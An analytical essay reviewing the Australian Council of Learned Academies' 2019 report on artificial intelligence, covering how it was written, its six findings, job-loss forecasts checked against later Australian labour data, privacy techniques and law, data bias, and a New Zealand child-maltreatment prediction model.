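# The Australian Council of Learned Academies' 2019 report on artificial intelligence

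## How the report was commissioned and written

Australia's four national academies (for science, the humanities, the social sciences, and technology and engineering) give joint advice, often to government, through the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA). In July 2019 ACOLA published a study of more than 230 pages on artificial intelligence (AI) and how Australia should prepare for it. *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy and colleagues, 2019) covers topics from mining robots to the rights of Indigenous peoples over data about them, and groups its proposals under six key findings. It synthesises existing research and arguments, with no experiments or surveys of its own, so its worth depends on whom ACOLA asked and how the authors used the answers.

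The report belongs to a series called Horizon Scanning, which surveys how technologies may develop over roughly the next decade so that governments can prepare. In The New Daily's *Artificial Intelligence has mind-boggling potential, but the global risks are profound*, Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who co-chaired the work, described it as a way for decision-makers to look at the challenges and opportunities that technologies pose. ACOLA's three earlier scans covered energy storage, precision medicine and synthetic biology.

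Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, commissioned the AI report on behalf of the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the government. The Australian Research Council funded it, along with the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the department then responsible for industry and science. According to ACOLA's launch release, *Human Intelligence the key to the Artificial Intelligence age* (2019), Finkel said the National Science and Technology Council wanted "an intellectual context" for deciding what living well in the age of AI would mean.

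ACOLA held its first workshop on 22 September 2017, after Canada had released a national AI strategy in March and China had followed in July. By the time Walsh and colleagues were writing, France had promised €1.5 billion for AI projects by 2022 and Germany €3 billion over six years. Australia had no formal strategy, but its government had announced A$29.9 million over four years, partly for a technology roadmap and a national ethics framework. Walsh and colleagues thought Australia would probably begin by receiving technology and data standards from abroad, and they warned that without investment, other countries' decisions would shape Australian society.

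### Who wrote it, and how

Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), shared the chair with Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford. The other five members of the working group were:

- Genevieve Bell, a cultural anthropologist at the Australian National University and a vice president at Intel
- Anthony Elliott, a sociologist at the University of South Australia
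- James Maclaurin, a philosopher of science at the University of Otago in New Zealand
- Iven Mareels, a systems engineer who ran IBM's research laboratory in Australia
- Fiona Wood, a burns surgeon and researcher in Western Australia

Maclaurin's presence reflects a partnership. ACOLA worked with New Zealand's academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, and much of the advice addresses both countries.

ACOLA held scoping workshops in September 2017 and June 2018 to decide what the report should cover. It asked experts for written submissions, known as input papers, and received about 70, on subjects as narrow as quantum machine learning and as broad as trust. On 24 August 2018 the working group met its advisers in Melbourne to synthesise the papers it had received. The group then wrote the chapters with help from ACOLA's staff, and ACOLA put the original papers on its website.

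The last step was peer review by Nikola Kasabov, who works on neural computing; Russell Lansbury, a scholar of employment relations; and Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. ACOLA asked them to declare conflicts of interest but did not ask them to endorse the report's conclusions.

The report came out in 2019, eleven months after the Melbourne workshop, and parts of it were already out of date. Its passage on Europe, for example, still says that the EU "plans to release documents" on its ethical approach in late 2018.

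A process like this can map a field quickly. A government can use it to learn which laws already apply and where a lawyer, a disability researcher and an engineer have all found the same problem. That is useful for a country without a strategy. But the process can't settle factual disputes, because nobody gathered the data needed to do so. A consultancy's forecast of job losses doesn't become more reliable when seven professors repeat it. It is also hard to know how typical the 70 papers are of expert opinion, because there is no explanation in the back matter of how ACOLA chose the people it wrote to.

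Some contributors had a stake in the report's conclusions. Google Australia supplied a paper on employment and the workforce, and the technology arm of Westpac, one of Australia's big banks, supplied one on financial technology. Two commercial law firms, Norton Rose Fulbright and Herbert Smith Freehills, supplied papers on data protection and on legal and ethical issues, and the chapter on regulation is partly based on them. Other contributors also covered each of these subjects. Two other papers dealt with employment, for example, and the Australian Human Rights Commission also contributed to the regulation chapter. That chapter lists its credits together at the start, so readers can't tell whether a sentence about liability draws on a law firm's paper or an academic's without checking the original papers.

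Members of the working group also wrote some of the input papers. Levy wrote the paper on fake news, Elliott one of the papers on identity, and Mareels one of the two on the environment, while Maclaurin co-wrote the paper on discrimination and bias. The environment section includes a case study of an IBM system for tackling China's air pollution. Finkel, the client, attended the workshops. None of this was improper, and the members were chosen for their expertise, but the report is less independent of the working group and the client than a count of 70 outside papers would suggest.

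### The definition, the horizons and the six findings

Walsh and colleagues define AI as a collection of interrelated technologies for solving problems and performing tasks "that, when humans do them, requires thinking". The definition covers machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples, as well as language processing, speech recognition, computer vision and automated planning. On its own it would also cover a pocket calculator, since most people have to think to do long division. Walsh and colleagues therefore add that AI differs from simpler software in handling ambiguity, conflicting objectives and uncertainty.

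The report is less accurate on the details. Chapter 1 sorts AI into four types (narrow, "emerging and disruptive", general and superhuman) and says that people often refer to unsupervised learning as machine learning. Supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, are both kinds of machine learning. The error is small, but writing chapters from input papers makes this kind of error more likely, and the papers credited for Chapter 1 are about trade, global governance and geopolitics rather than the technology.

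The report sets no formal time horizon, but it loosely uses "short term" for the next 5 years, "medium term" for about 10 to 15 years and "long term" for more than 20. Counting from publication in 2019, the short term ended in 2024, the medium term runs from about 2029 to 2034 and the long term begins after about 2039.

Cut to a sentence each, the six key findings are:

1. AI offers major economic, social and environmental benefits but also carries global risks, including technological unemployment and lethal autonomous weapons, so society should steer it towards prosperity and less inequity.
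2. People will accept AI only if they trust it, and earning that trust takes continuing public consultation.
3. Safe development depends on strong governance and on regulation that can respond to change without stifling innovation.
4. AI runs on data, so it needs secure and accessible digital infrastructure, particularly for rural and remote populations.
5. The workforce will need skills from the humanities and social sciences as well as from science and engineering, which calls for education from early childhood onwards and a supportive immigration policy.
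6. An independently led AI body should bring government, academia and industry together.

"Finding" is a generous word for most of these. They are proposals and value judgements, which evidence can inform but can't establish.

In November 2020 ACOLA condensed the report into a short summary paper, *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence*. It covers applications in seven sectors and has some pages on data, work and community trust. It omits the six findings and the proposal for an independent body. It also doesn't mention autonomous weapons, which the full report mentions in its first finding.

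### Autonomous weapons

In Box 10, Walsh and colleagues define an autonomous weapon as an AI system that, once a human has programmed and activated it, can identify and track a target and deliver lethal force without further intervention. They borrow three categories from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. A weapon with a human "in the loop" uses force only on command. One with a human "on the loop" acts by itself, but an operator can override it. One with the human "out of the loop" selects and attacks targets with no human input. The first category doesn't fit the definition, because a weapon that waits for a command still needs a person to intervene.

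None of this requires general intelligence, so a report about narrow systems could cover weapons. The report argues that Australia has an interest in seeing such weapons regulated because its forces will meet them in conflict zones. Australia makes few of them, so it won't influence them by building better ones, but it can press for norms through the United Nations talks on conventional weapons.

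After that, the report hardly mentions weapons. None of the points under the first finding concerns them, nor do any of the five actions suggested for a national framework. The authors expect military command structures to keep decisions about lethal force with humans, but cite no evidence for this. In Box 11, they suggest that a robot able to recognise defenceless civilians might be less likely than a stressed soldier to take revenge on them.

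The report's position on lethal autonomous weapons is much milder than that of its co-chair, Walsh. He has campaigned for years for a ban, and in UNSW's *Rise of the killer robot* he argues that machines don't have the ethics to decide who lives and who dies. Perhaps the seven authors, each from a different background, could agree only on "appropriately regulated". The report describes these weapons as a global risk but includes very little on what Australia should do about it beyond attending the talks.

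### What the authors left out

Walsh and colleagues excluded three subjects from the report. Cybersecurity already had its own government programs, and ACOLA was preparing a separate report on the Internet of Things. The third was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match the full breadth of human ability. The report describes AGI as an ambitious goal that may never be achieved and that, if it is, should take "many decades or even centuries".

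The report cites no source for its estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and a few pages later it describes scientists as divided on how close AGI is. UNSW reported that Toby Walsh, who helped write the report, has named 2062 as the year when AI will match human intelligence. The blurb for one of his talks, UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Toby Walsh*, attributes the same date to experts. That is 43 years after the report, which counts as many decades but is far short of centuries.

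The report gives existential risk, the possibility that AI might end human life, one short box. In Box 23 Walsh and colleagues grant that most commentators see some future threat from an uncontrolled superhuman AI. They mention one response, designing morality into machines, and then place the matter "well beyond the timeframe of this report". This is odd, because the report has no formal timeframe and its long term is open-ended. A better reason for the brief treatment is that a horizon scan looks about ten years ahead, and in 2019 few people expected AGI by 2029. Their example of the state of the art was AlphaZero, a program that played Go and chess better than any human but couldn't learn poker or translate English into Mandarin. Still, none of the 70 or so input papers is about AGI or existential risk. Price, who helped to found a research centre on existential risk, was a reviewer, but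 the working group had gathered almost nothing on the subject for him to review.

By late 2026 the ten-year defence had become hard to sustain. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' warnings that superintelligent AI, which would go well past AGI, might arrive as soon as 2027. Genewein (2026), of Google DeepMind, treated the step beyond AGI, once a matter of philosophical speculation, as a subject for empirical research and governance in *What comes after AGI?*. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, which is one researcher's judgement rather than a measurement. Some people disagree about the timing. Toby Ord, who studies existential risk at Oxford, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. That now counts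 as a sceptical view, though it is still far short of centuries.

Walsh's view has also shifted. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (Walsh, July 2025), he called it "entirely reasonable" to suppose that AI will match human intelligence within our children's lifetime, and said it might happen within our own. By October 2026 he was giving a library talk on a new book, *God AI*, which The Weekly Times' *Author's platform* (2026) advertised as a guide to what happens when machines outsmart us.

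Walsh has not become very worried about AGI itself. In the 2025 article he argues that intelligent people overrate intelligence and that the real risk is power. He says AGI would have to exist within existing power structures, and "my AGI is going to be competing against your AGI". In his February 2026 address to Australia's National Press Club, according to UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026), he called for new AI laws and talked mostly about harms from products already in use, such as scam advertisements, deepfakes and dangerous medical advice.

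The 2019 report left AGI out on the grounds that it was far away. Walsh later argued instead that AGI would be manageable even if it came soon, a separate claim that needs its own defence. The phrase "my AGI" implies that each system stays under its owner's control, which people who worry about existential risk doubt. If Walsh is right that power is the danger, a report about AI and society could fairly have covered who would own such systems and what the owners could do with them.

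## What the report said about jobs and the economy

The report discusses unemployment at much greater length than autonomous weapons. Chapter 3 covers employment and education, and part of Chapter 4 covers economic inequality. Walsh and colleagues collected forecasts that between a fifth and a half of workers were in threatened jobs, and advised Australia to prepare without waiting to see which forecasts were right.

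### Counting occupations

The best-known forecast in Chapter 3 is by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who first published it in 2013. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements, using job descriptions from a US government database, and then used it to score 702 occupations. About 47% of American workers were in occupations that scored above 0.7, which Frey and Osborne called high risk. They were estimating what machines might become able to do over a decade or two, and did not predict how many people would lose their jobs.

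Other researchers repeated the exercise for Britain and Australia, and the report gives the three results as a range of 40 to 50% of jobs. Any mistakes in the Oxford group's judgements of the original 70 occupations would skew all three results in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies.

Osborne also worked on a 2017 study led by Hasan Bakhshi, which found that only about a fifth of workers were in occupations likely to shrink. Bakhshi's team asked experts whether demand for an occupation would rise or fall by 2030 for any reason, including automation, trade and ageing populations. An occupation can be easy to automate and still grow, so much of the difference between a fifth and a half arises because the studies asked different questions.

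The report also repeats a World Economic Forum forecast that 15 developed countries would lose a net 5 million jobs by 2020. The report came out about a year before the forecast period ended, and the pandemic then made the forecast impossible to check fairly.

The numbers change again if researchers count tasks. The McKinsey Global Institute's *A Future That Works* (2017) found that machines could do every activity in fewer than 5% of occupations, but at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations. People could therefore quote the same study to alarm or to reassure.

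### Counting tasks: the sales assistant

Most of the report's task-based figures for Australia come from AlphaBeta's *The Automation Advantage* (2017), a consultancy study that Google commissioned. One of its examples is a sales assistant who works 40 hours a week. In 2000 the assistant spent 12 of those hours on tasks a machine could do, such as scanning items, and 28 on everything else. By 2015 the assistant still had a job but spent only 3 hours on the tasks a machine could do and 37 on other work, with the extra nine hours going to customers.

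Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92% chance of being automatable, so they counted all of them as at high risk. AlphaBeta counted only 3 hours of a retail assistant's week as left to automate.

The 12 hours and the 3 hours both come from a model built by AlphaBeta, not from timing sales assistants. AlphaBeta started with US survey data on how often workers in 964 occupations do each of more than 2,000 activities. It converted the answers into weekly counts, so that "several times a day" became 20 times a week. It then assumed that everyone in a broad occupational group takes equally long over the same activity, and looked for the set of times that best added up to a 40-hour week. Many sets of times fit, because there are more activities than occupations, so AlphaBeta chose the times *t* that minimise ‖*Ft* − *h*‖² + μ‖*t*‖², where *F* holds the weekly counts, *h* holds the 40-hour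 weeks, and μ sets a penalty on large values. Finally, it matched American occupations to Australian ones and extended the trend between 2006 and 2014 back to 2000 and forward to 2030.

The report's most alarming Australian figure, 3.5 million workers at high risk of displacement by 2030, comes from the same study. AlphaBeta ranked occupations by their share of automatable work and labelled the top third of workers "high-risk". Although these workers spent an average of 70% of their time on automatable tasks, this definition would put a third of the workforce at high risk in any year, whatever machines could do. AlphaBeta's definition of automation also includes combine harvesters and spell checkers. AlphaBeta warned that 20% of the most vulnerable workers, about 700,000 people, could become jobless if they were neglected. Chapter 4 of the report nevertheless says that AI automation could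 displace 3.5 million workers.

### The A$2.2 trillion

AlphaBeta's growth figures come from comparing two versions of Australia in 2030. In the first, people spend all the time that machines save them on other productive work, while in the second they spend none of it that way and work fewer hours. GDP grows from about A$1.6 trillion in 2015 to A$2.6 trillion in the first version and A$2.3 trillion in the second. The gap between them, added up over 15 years and discounted at 3% a year, is A$1.2 trillion, which is the cost of failing to find people other work. Both versions are extremes, and AlphaBeta expected the real outcome to lie somewhere in the middle. It estimated that if Australian firms also automated as fast as American ones, they would add another A$1 trillion, making A$2.2 trillion in total.

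The report correctly gives the smaller figure as a total for 2015 to 2030. But Chapter 4 says automation could add A$2.2 trillion to "annual income" by 2030, citing Marin-Guzman and Bailey instead of AlphaBeta. This can't be right, because A$2.2 trillion is more than Australia's GDP in 2015. On AlphaBeta's numbers, the A$1.2 trillion part corresponds to about A$250 billion in 2030. The report then argues that most of the gains won't reach workers as higher wages, but its error leaves readers thinking those gains are far larger than AlphaBeta estimated.

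### Tasks first, then occupations

Walsh and colleagues were somewhat suspicious of the forecasts because many relied on subjective ratings of how routine or creative a job is, which could exaggerate job losses. They expected AI to change tasks before it removed occupations, because most jobs combine several connected tasks and a person still has to do whatever the machine can't. They expected routine manual and clerical work to be exposed in the short term and higher-skilled work in the medium term. They also called for more research by academics and independent organisations, which is fair given the figures that Google paid for.

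The report advised preparing even though the forecasts might be wrong. That makes sense for measures that would be useful either way, such as retraining. The report noted that routine jobs may have declined because of globalisation as much as automation, and retraining helps workers who lose their jobs to either.

The report's case study of psychologists goes further than the rest of the chapter. It divides the job, which forecasters usually treat as safe from automation, into four tasks (assessing a client, explaining the problem, intervening and evaluating the result) and argues that machines could do much of each. Its best evidence concerns assessment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that combining test results by formula was almost always more accurate than relying on a clinician's judgement, and later research has supported him.

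The argument about treatment is weaker. It rests on the assumption that the relationship between therapist and client matters less now that cognitive behavioural therapy dominates, although a large body of research links that relationship to how well clients do. The case study's conclusion is that only a small proportion of today's psychologists will still be needed, with no estimate of how many or by when. Several of the works it cites are by Mike Innes, who wrote the input paper on psychological services. The case is an example of how a task-by-task analysis can produce a forecast as drastic as Frey and Osborne's if the analyst decides that every task can be automated.

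### Jobs that get worse

The report also discusses how work can change for people who keep their jobs, which employment figures don't measure. It focuses on work design, the way an employer arranges tasks and responsibilities. People tend to do better in jobs that give them some control, variety, feedback, contact with others and a reasonable workload. Employers may take these away if they automate whatever they can and leave staff with the remaining tasks.

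One example is a Scandinavian car company that introduced a global purchasing system. Its purchasers had been skilled people with a lot of responsibility, but afterwards they mostly followed standard procedures, with more bureaucracy and a heavier workload. Research found that electronic monitoring tends to reduce workers' autonomy and increase stress, but less so where the employer is supportive and involves staff in designing the system. The report therefore suggests training in work design for the people who make these decisions, including managers and IT staff.

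This evidence concerns older technologies, but it is firmer than most of the chapter because it describes what happened to actual workers. It also fits poorly with AlphaBeta's claim that automation would make 62% of low-skilled workers happier in their jobs by 2030. AlphaBeta compared satisfaction across occupations and counted any predicted improvement, however small. Average satisfaction scores for its six kinds of task ranged only from 7.4 to 7.8 out of 10.

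### Inequality and the proposals

The report describes inequality in Australia as fairly stable on average over recent decades, though the top 1% and top 10% of earners had taken a growing share of national income since 1980. It gives several reasons why AI could widen the gap. Workers whose skills complement AI can command higher wages, and most of them are already well educated. Middle-skilled jobs, which help people move up to better work, may disappear. If income shifts from wages to the owners of capital, governments will also find it harder to tax. Past technologies eventually raised living standards, but often took more than 50 years, longer than a career, to spread.

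The main proposals follow from this:

- **Retraining and income support.** Displaced workers may lack the skills for new jobs, so governments should concentrate on the most vulnerable types of employment and support people while they move. The report also lists progressive taxation and minimum wages as ways to share the gains.
- **Education that joins the sciences and humanities.** AI developers need to understand ethics, law and social effects, and humanities students need to understand data. The report expects demand to grow for judgement and interpersonal skills, and wants learning to continue throughout working life, partly through short online qualifications.
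- **Skilled migration.** A 2018 report by Deloitte Access Economics expected Australia to need almost 100,000 more technology workers by 2023, while its universities produced fewer than 5,000 domestic graduates in the field a year. Hence the fifth finding's call for "a supportive immigration policy".
- **Universal basic income.** This is a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The report says Australia could consider it if AI displaces many workers, perhaps starting with vulnerable groups.

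The report puts the cost of a full basic income at 5 to 10% of GDP, citing the economist John Quiggin, but doesn't explain the estimate fully. In 2015, 10% of GDP was about A$164 billion, or less than A$7,000 a year for each of Australia's roughly 24 million people, which is too little to live on. The estimate makes sense only as a net cost, after subtracting what the government would save on existing benefits and recover through tax.

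### What Australian data show so far

The report was right about tasks, at least for the first few years of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code). *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), by the government's workforce agency, Jobs and Skills Australia, found that the technology was more likely to augment jobs than replace them. The agency also scored occupations by their exposure to automation, and other parts of government have since compared those scores with employment.

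The most detailed comparison, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *The AI and employment in Australia report* (2026), found slower employment growth in exposed occupations but no evidence of broad upheaval. *Australia's first government study of AI and jobs* (Neely, 2026) reports that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 5.6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. The department estimated that employment in exposed occupations was about 2% below its earlier trend, but warned that this estimate was sensitive to modelling choices.

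In November 2026 a Reserve Bank economist reached a similar view. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026) found little evidence of material disruption and tentative signs of weakness among younger workers in exposed occupations. Major cautions that exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, not necessarily what employers use it for. Comparing occupations could also miss an effect common to all of them. Job advertisements suggest that young workers' prospects depend on how employers use AI. *The AI jobs debate has a twist* (Gupta, 2026) reported an analysis by the job site SEEK in which early-career openings grew in occupations where AI mostly assists people and shrank where it mostly does the work itself.

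The Australian Bureau of Statistics has started asking employers whether AI has affected their job vacancies. In its *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026), about 82% of businesses said it had not, 4% said it had reduced them and fewer than 1% said it had increased them. In information media and telecommunications, 16% reported a reduction. The survey leaves out businesses with fewer than five employees and doesn't cover existing jobs. Total vacancies were 31.2% below their peak, according to Xinhua's *Two-thirds of Australian businesses expect no AI impact on job vacancies* (2026), but they peaked in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

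None of this refutes Frey and Osborne, who estimated what machines could do, or AlphaBeta's displacement figure, which runs to 2030. Unemployment was 4.4% in May 2026, so mass displacement had not begun. But the employment comparison by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) stops in February 2026, so it can't show the effect of anything released since. The department also warned that changes to the official labour force survey between April and August would interrupt the quarterly data.

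The forecasters did worse at predicting whose work AI would affect first. AlphaBeta gave a software developer writing a new program as one example of a task machines were unlikely to take over soon. But the exposure scores Major used put software developers in the most exposed group, along with clerical and administrative workers. Walsh and colleagues had expected clerical work to be exposed early, but not higher-skilled work such as programming.

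Labour productivity has also grown more slowly than AlphaBeta's baseline of 1.4% a year to 2030. Growth has averaged 0.3% a year over the past decade, according to EY (2026), another consultancy. Many things affect productivity, so this doesn't show that automation failed, but it does make the estimate of trillions of dollars look optimistic.

Newer forecasts have since replaced the old ones. EY projects that greater use of AI could raise GDP by 2.6 to 3.2% by 2036 and support 36,000 to 44,000 extra full-time jobs. In the Bureau of Statistics survey, 8% of businesses expected AI to reduce their vacancies over the next 12 months, twice the share that had already seen a reduction. Jobs and Skills Australia has also modelled the wider economy, but it calls its results "illustrative scenarios", a description that also fits AlphaBeta's A$2.2 trillion figure.

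## Data, privacy and the risk of unequal treatment

Machine learning needs large datasets, often about people. In Chapters 6 and 7 and part of Chapter 4, Walsh and colleagues ask how Australia can use such data without exposing people's private information or treating some people worse than others. Researchers had already demonstrated many of the problems these chapters describe, so the evidence is stronger than in the employment chapter, which relies on forecasts.

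### How anonymous records get their names back

Re-identification means working out who a person is from data without names or other identifiers, usually by linking it to other information. In 2016 Australia's health department published billing records covering about a tenth of the population, with names removed. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague showed in 2017 that a few known facts about a patient, such as her year of birth and roughly when she had children, could be enough to pick out her record. Anyone who found it could then read about her other treatments. Walsh and colleagues cite this work, and Culnane and Teague wrote the report's input paper on data storage and security.

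People can do this by hand, but AI finds such patterns faster and in far more records. The risk also grows after a dataset is published, as other datasets appear that someone can link to it.

Australian privacy law deals poorly with data that identifies people only when linked to other data. The Privacy Act covers information about anyone "reasonably identifiable" and treats data as either personal or not. But the same file can be anonymous to one company and personal to another that has a second dataset to link it to. Privacy laws in Queensland, Victoria and New South Wales refer to people identifiable "from the information", which may not cover identification by linking at all.

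### Why consent notices fail

Australian privacy law relies heavily on notice and consent. A company explains in a privacy policy what it will do with people's data, and they agree or go elsewhere. Walsh and colleagues doubt that this protects people much. Few people read long policies, and short ones leave out important details. People also tend to accept distant risks for immediate convenience. When companies collect data, they often don't know what they will later use it for, and asking for consent again is expensive.

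In one example, a system that screens job applicants reveals that their choice of web browser predicts their performance better than their applications do. The employer couldn't have warned applicants about this because nobody knew it, and telling them afterwards is useless.

Better notices wouldn't solve another problem, which Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of data, call the "tyranny of the minority". If 2% of a phone company's customers let it see their medical records, the company could look for calling patterns common among those with depression. It could then search for the same patterns among the other 98% and guess at their health, even though they refused to disclose it. This only works if the company has some data on the people who refused, and a phone company always has their calling records.

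Walsh and colleagues suggest moving the burden of protecting privacy from individuals to the organisations that hold their data, and regulating what those organisations do with it. For instance, a law could ban the use of genetic information in hiring, even if applicants had agreed to it. This is the best argument in the data chapters because it doesn't depend on well-written privacy policies.

### Calculating without sharing

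Chapter 6 also describes ways to learn from data without handing it over. With secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own figures secret. The report's example is a group of pharmacists who want to know their total sales of a medicine.

Here is one way to do it, with invented figures. Pharmacies A, B and C sold 40, 25 and 60 packets. Each splits its figure into three numbers, picking two at random and choosing the third so that the three add up to its figure if you ignore the thousands. Each pharmacy then keeps one number and sends one to each of the others.

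| Pharmacy | Packets sold (secret) | Number for A | Number for B | Number for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 312 | 905 | 823 |
| B | 25 | 671 | 148 | 206 |
| C | 60 | 559 | 730 | 771 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | | 542 | 783 | 800 |

Each pharmacy then announces the total of the numbers it holds. The totals add up to 2,125, and dropping the thousands gives 125, the correct answer. A has received only 671 and 559, which look random, and it can learn nothing from them about what B or C sold.

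The answer can still reveal private information. A knows its own sales, so it can work out that B and C sold 85 packets between them, and if B shares its figure, A can work out C's. Walsh and colleagues make the same point about elections, where a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted. Speed is another limit, because addition is quick but complex machine learning soon becomes impractical.

Differential privacy limits what the answer reveals by adding random noise, so that nobody can be confident whether a particular person's record is in the data. Formally, let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) for every set of possible results *S*. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. If each customer bought at most one packet, the pharmacists could publish 125 plus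 noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε at 0.5, the published figure would be off by 2 on average, and one customer's purchase could make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely.

This protection weakens with repeated answers. If the pharmacists answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and get very close to 125. Noise also does the most damage to figures about small groups, since an error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 125 but makes a count of 3 useless. Differential privacy hides whether a particular customer took part, but the phone company can still learn which calling patterns go with depression and apply them to everyone else.

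In federated learning, organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. Each one trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. In the report's glossary, Walsh and colleagues describe this as a technique of "extracting data" without compromising privacy. That is wrong, because the data stay where they are and the changes can still leak information about them. They do warn that not all such platforms have provable security. In their Australian examples, a tax office reporting platform and a government mapping site, organisations share or display data rather than train a model together.

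### Licences, trusts and the Turing Certificate

The legal proposals start with five standard licences for personal data, modelled on the Creative Commons licences for copyright. Under the strictest, only the organisation that collected the data could use it, for closely related purposes, and would then have to delete it. The loosest would let de-identified data circulate widely, though the same chapter describes de-identification as unreliable. People could choose their settings once and let their devices negotiate with each company, which would help those who never read privacy policies.

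In a data trust, trustees would decide who may use a set of data and for what. Unlike an individual ticking a consent box, they could consider the effects on people who never contributed data.

Data portability is the right to take your data to another provider. The European version covers what people supply and what a service observes, such as their search history, but not what the company infers from that data. Australia was introducing its own version, the Consumer Data Right, which would let someone looking for a home loan send their banking data to a comparison site. Portability is good for competition but does little for privacy, since more companies end up holding the data.

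Alan Finkel, the Chief Scientist who commissioned the report, had proposed a voluntary "Turing Certificate" for low-risk products such as phone apps and home assistants. Experts would write the standards with consumer and industry groups, and an independent auditor would check the product and the company's processes. Walsh and colleagues included the idea under their third key finding, along with privacy labels similar to the energy ratings on appliances. A voluntary certificate will mostly attract companies that already behave well, and restricting it to low-risk products leaves out the systems that could do the most harm, such as those that help decide who receives a benefit or loses custody of a child.

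### Australian privacy and data law since 2019

Parliament legislated for the Consumer Data Right in August 2019, a month after the report came out, and banks began sharing customers' data under it in 2020. The report also described a planned Data Sharing and Release Bill, which became the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022. The Act lets federal agencies share data with other government bodies and Australian universities for services, policy and research. Both projects were under way before the report.

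Privacy law has taken longer to change. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make or inform decisions that significantly affect people, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) from the OAIC, the national privacy regulator. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that the duty can cover ordinary software and decisions where a person has the final say. The duty is broad, but few people read privacy policies.

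A second set of changes is closer to what Walsh and colleagues wanted. In August 2026 the government published draft legislation that includes a "fair and reasonable" test. Ford identifies it as the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), from the Attorney-General's portfolio, says companies could no longer justify collecting more information than they need or using it in ways people would never expect. This would shift the burden from the customer to the company.

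The draft also includes a right to have personal information erased. In a 2014 survey cited in the report, more than 90% of Australians wanted to be able to do this. But people can only ask a company to delete their data if they know the company has it, and Walsh and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace every copy of their own browsing history. Australia's competition regulator also recommended an erasure right in July 2019, the month the report appeared.

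### People missing from the data

People can also lose out because organisations have too little data about them. Chapter 7 cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Walsh and colleagues give the accuracy as more than 95% for white men and only 20–35% for darker-skinned women, but the second range is actually the error rate. The programs were right about 65–79% of the time for darker-skinned women, which is still poor.

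The report cites sources from 2014 to 2016 to show which groups are missing from Australian data. Only 60% of people with disability had internet access at home, and they were 20% less likely to own smart devices. Older Australians used the internet half as often as younger people, and about a million people over 65 had never used it. Even when organisations collect data about these groups, analysts may discard it as an outlier.

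The fourth key finding calls for better digital infrastructure, particularly in rural and remote areas. As agencies move services online and cut back on face-to-face help, people without a connection can lose support they already had. Australia ranked 50th in the world for average connection speed in early 2017, at 11.1 megabits per second, compared with 14.7 in New Zealand and 28.6 in South Korea. These national averages don't measure how far remote areas lagged behind, and they predate the completion of the National Broadband Network in 2020. Cost was also a problem, as Australia ranked 12th of 86 countries for the availability of internet access but 28th for affordability.

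Collecting more data about people with disability conflicts with protecting their privacy. Analysts are likely to discard unusual records, which are also the easiest to re-identify. Adding noise to the data would protect these records, but it can make figures about a small group useless. The report recommends inclusive design, which involves people with a wide range of abilities from the start, but doesn't resolve this conflict.

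Inclusive design works best where the barrier is the product itself. Airport face recognition, for example, may reject blind travellers whose eyes the camera can't detect. A driverless car could give blind people more freedom, but not if they have to book it on a touch screen. A team at Cambridge built a calculator that estimates how many people a design will exclude because of the sight, hearing or grip it requires.

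### The New Zealand child-protection model

The report's main Indigenous case concerns a model that Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist then at the University of Auckland, and her team built in 2012 to predict which children would be maltreated by the age of five. According to *Governing by Algorithm* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), the team used records of 57,986 children whose families had received benefits. It kept 132 of 224 variables, including the time a caregiver had spent on unemployment benefit and the criminal records of the caregiver and any partner. The model's area under the curve, a standard measure, was 76%. This means that, given one child who was later maltreated and one who wasn't, the model would score the first higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

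The team left out ethnicity because it added little once the model included poverty and similar factors. But Māori children were much more likely to be exposed to those factors, and an ethical review found that they were overrepresented in the high-risk group. Walsh and colleagues warned that this could lead to excessive monitoring of Māori families and even the removal of children who were not at risk.

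The model never reached that stage. Officials proposed giving risk scores to all 60,000 children born in a year and watching for two years to see if the predictions came true, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). The minister, Anne Tolley, thought they meant to withhold help from children at risk. She wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the proposal and stopped it. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* says that every child would have received the usual support. Bukowitz and O’Loughlin conclude that her intervention ended the model's use in New Zealand.

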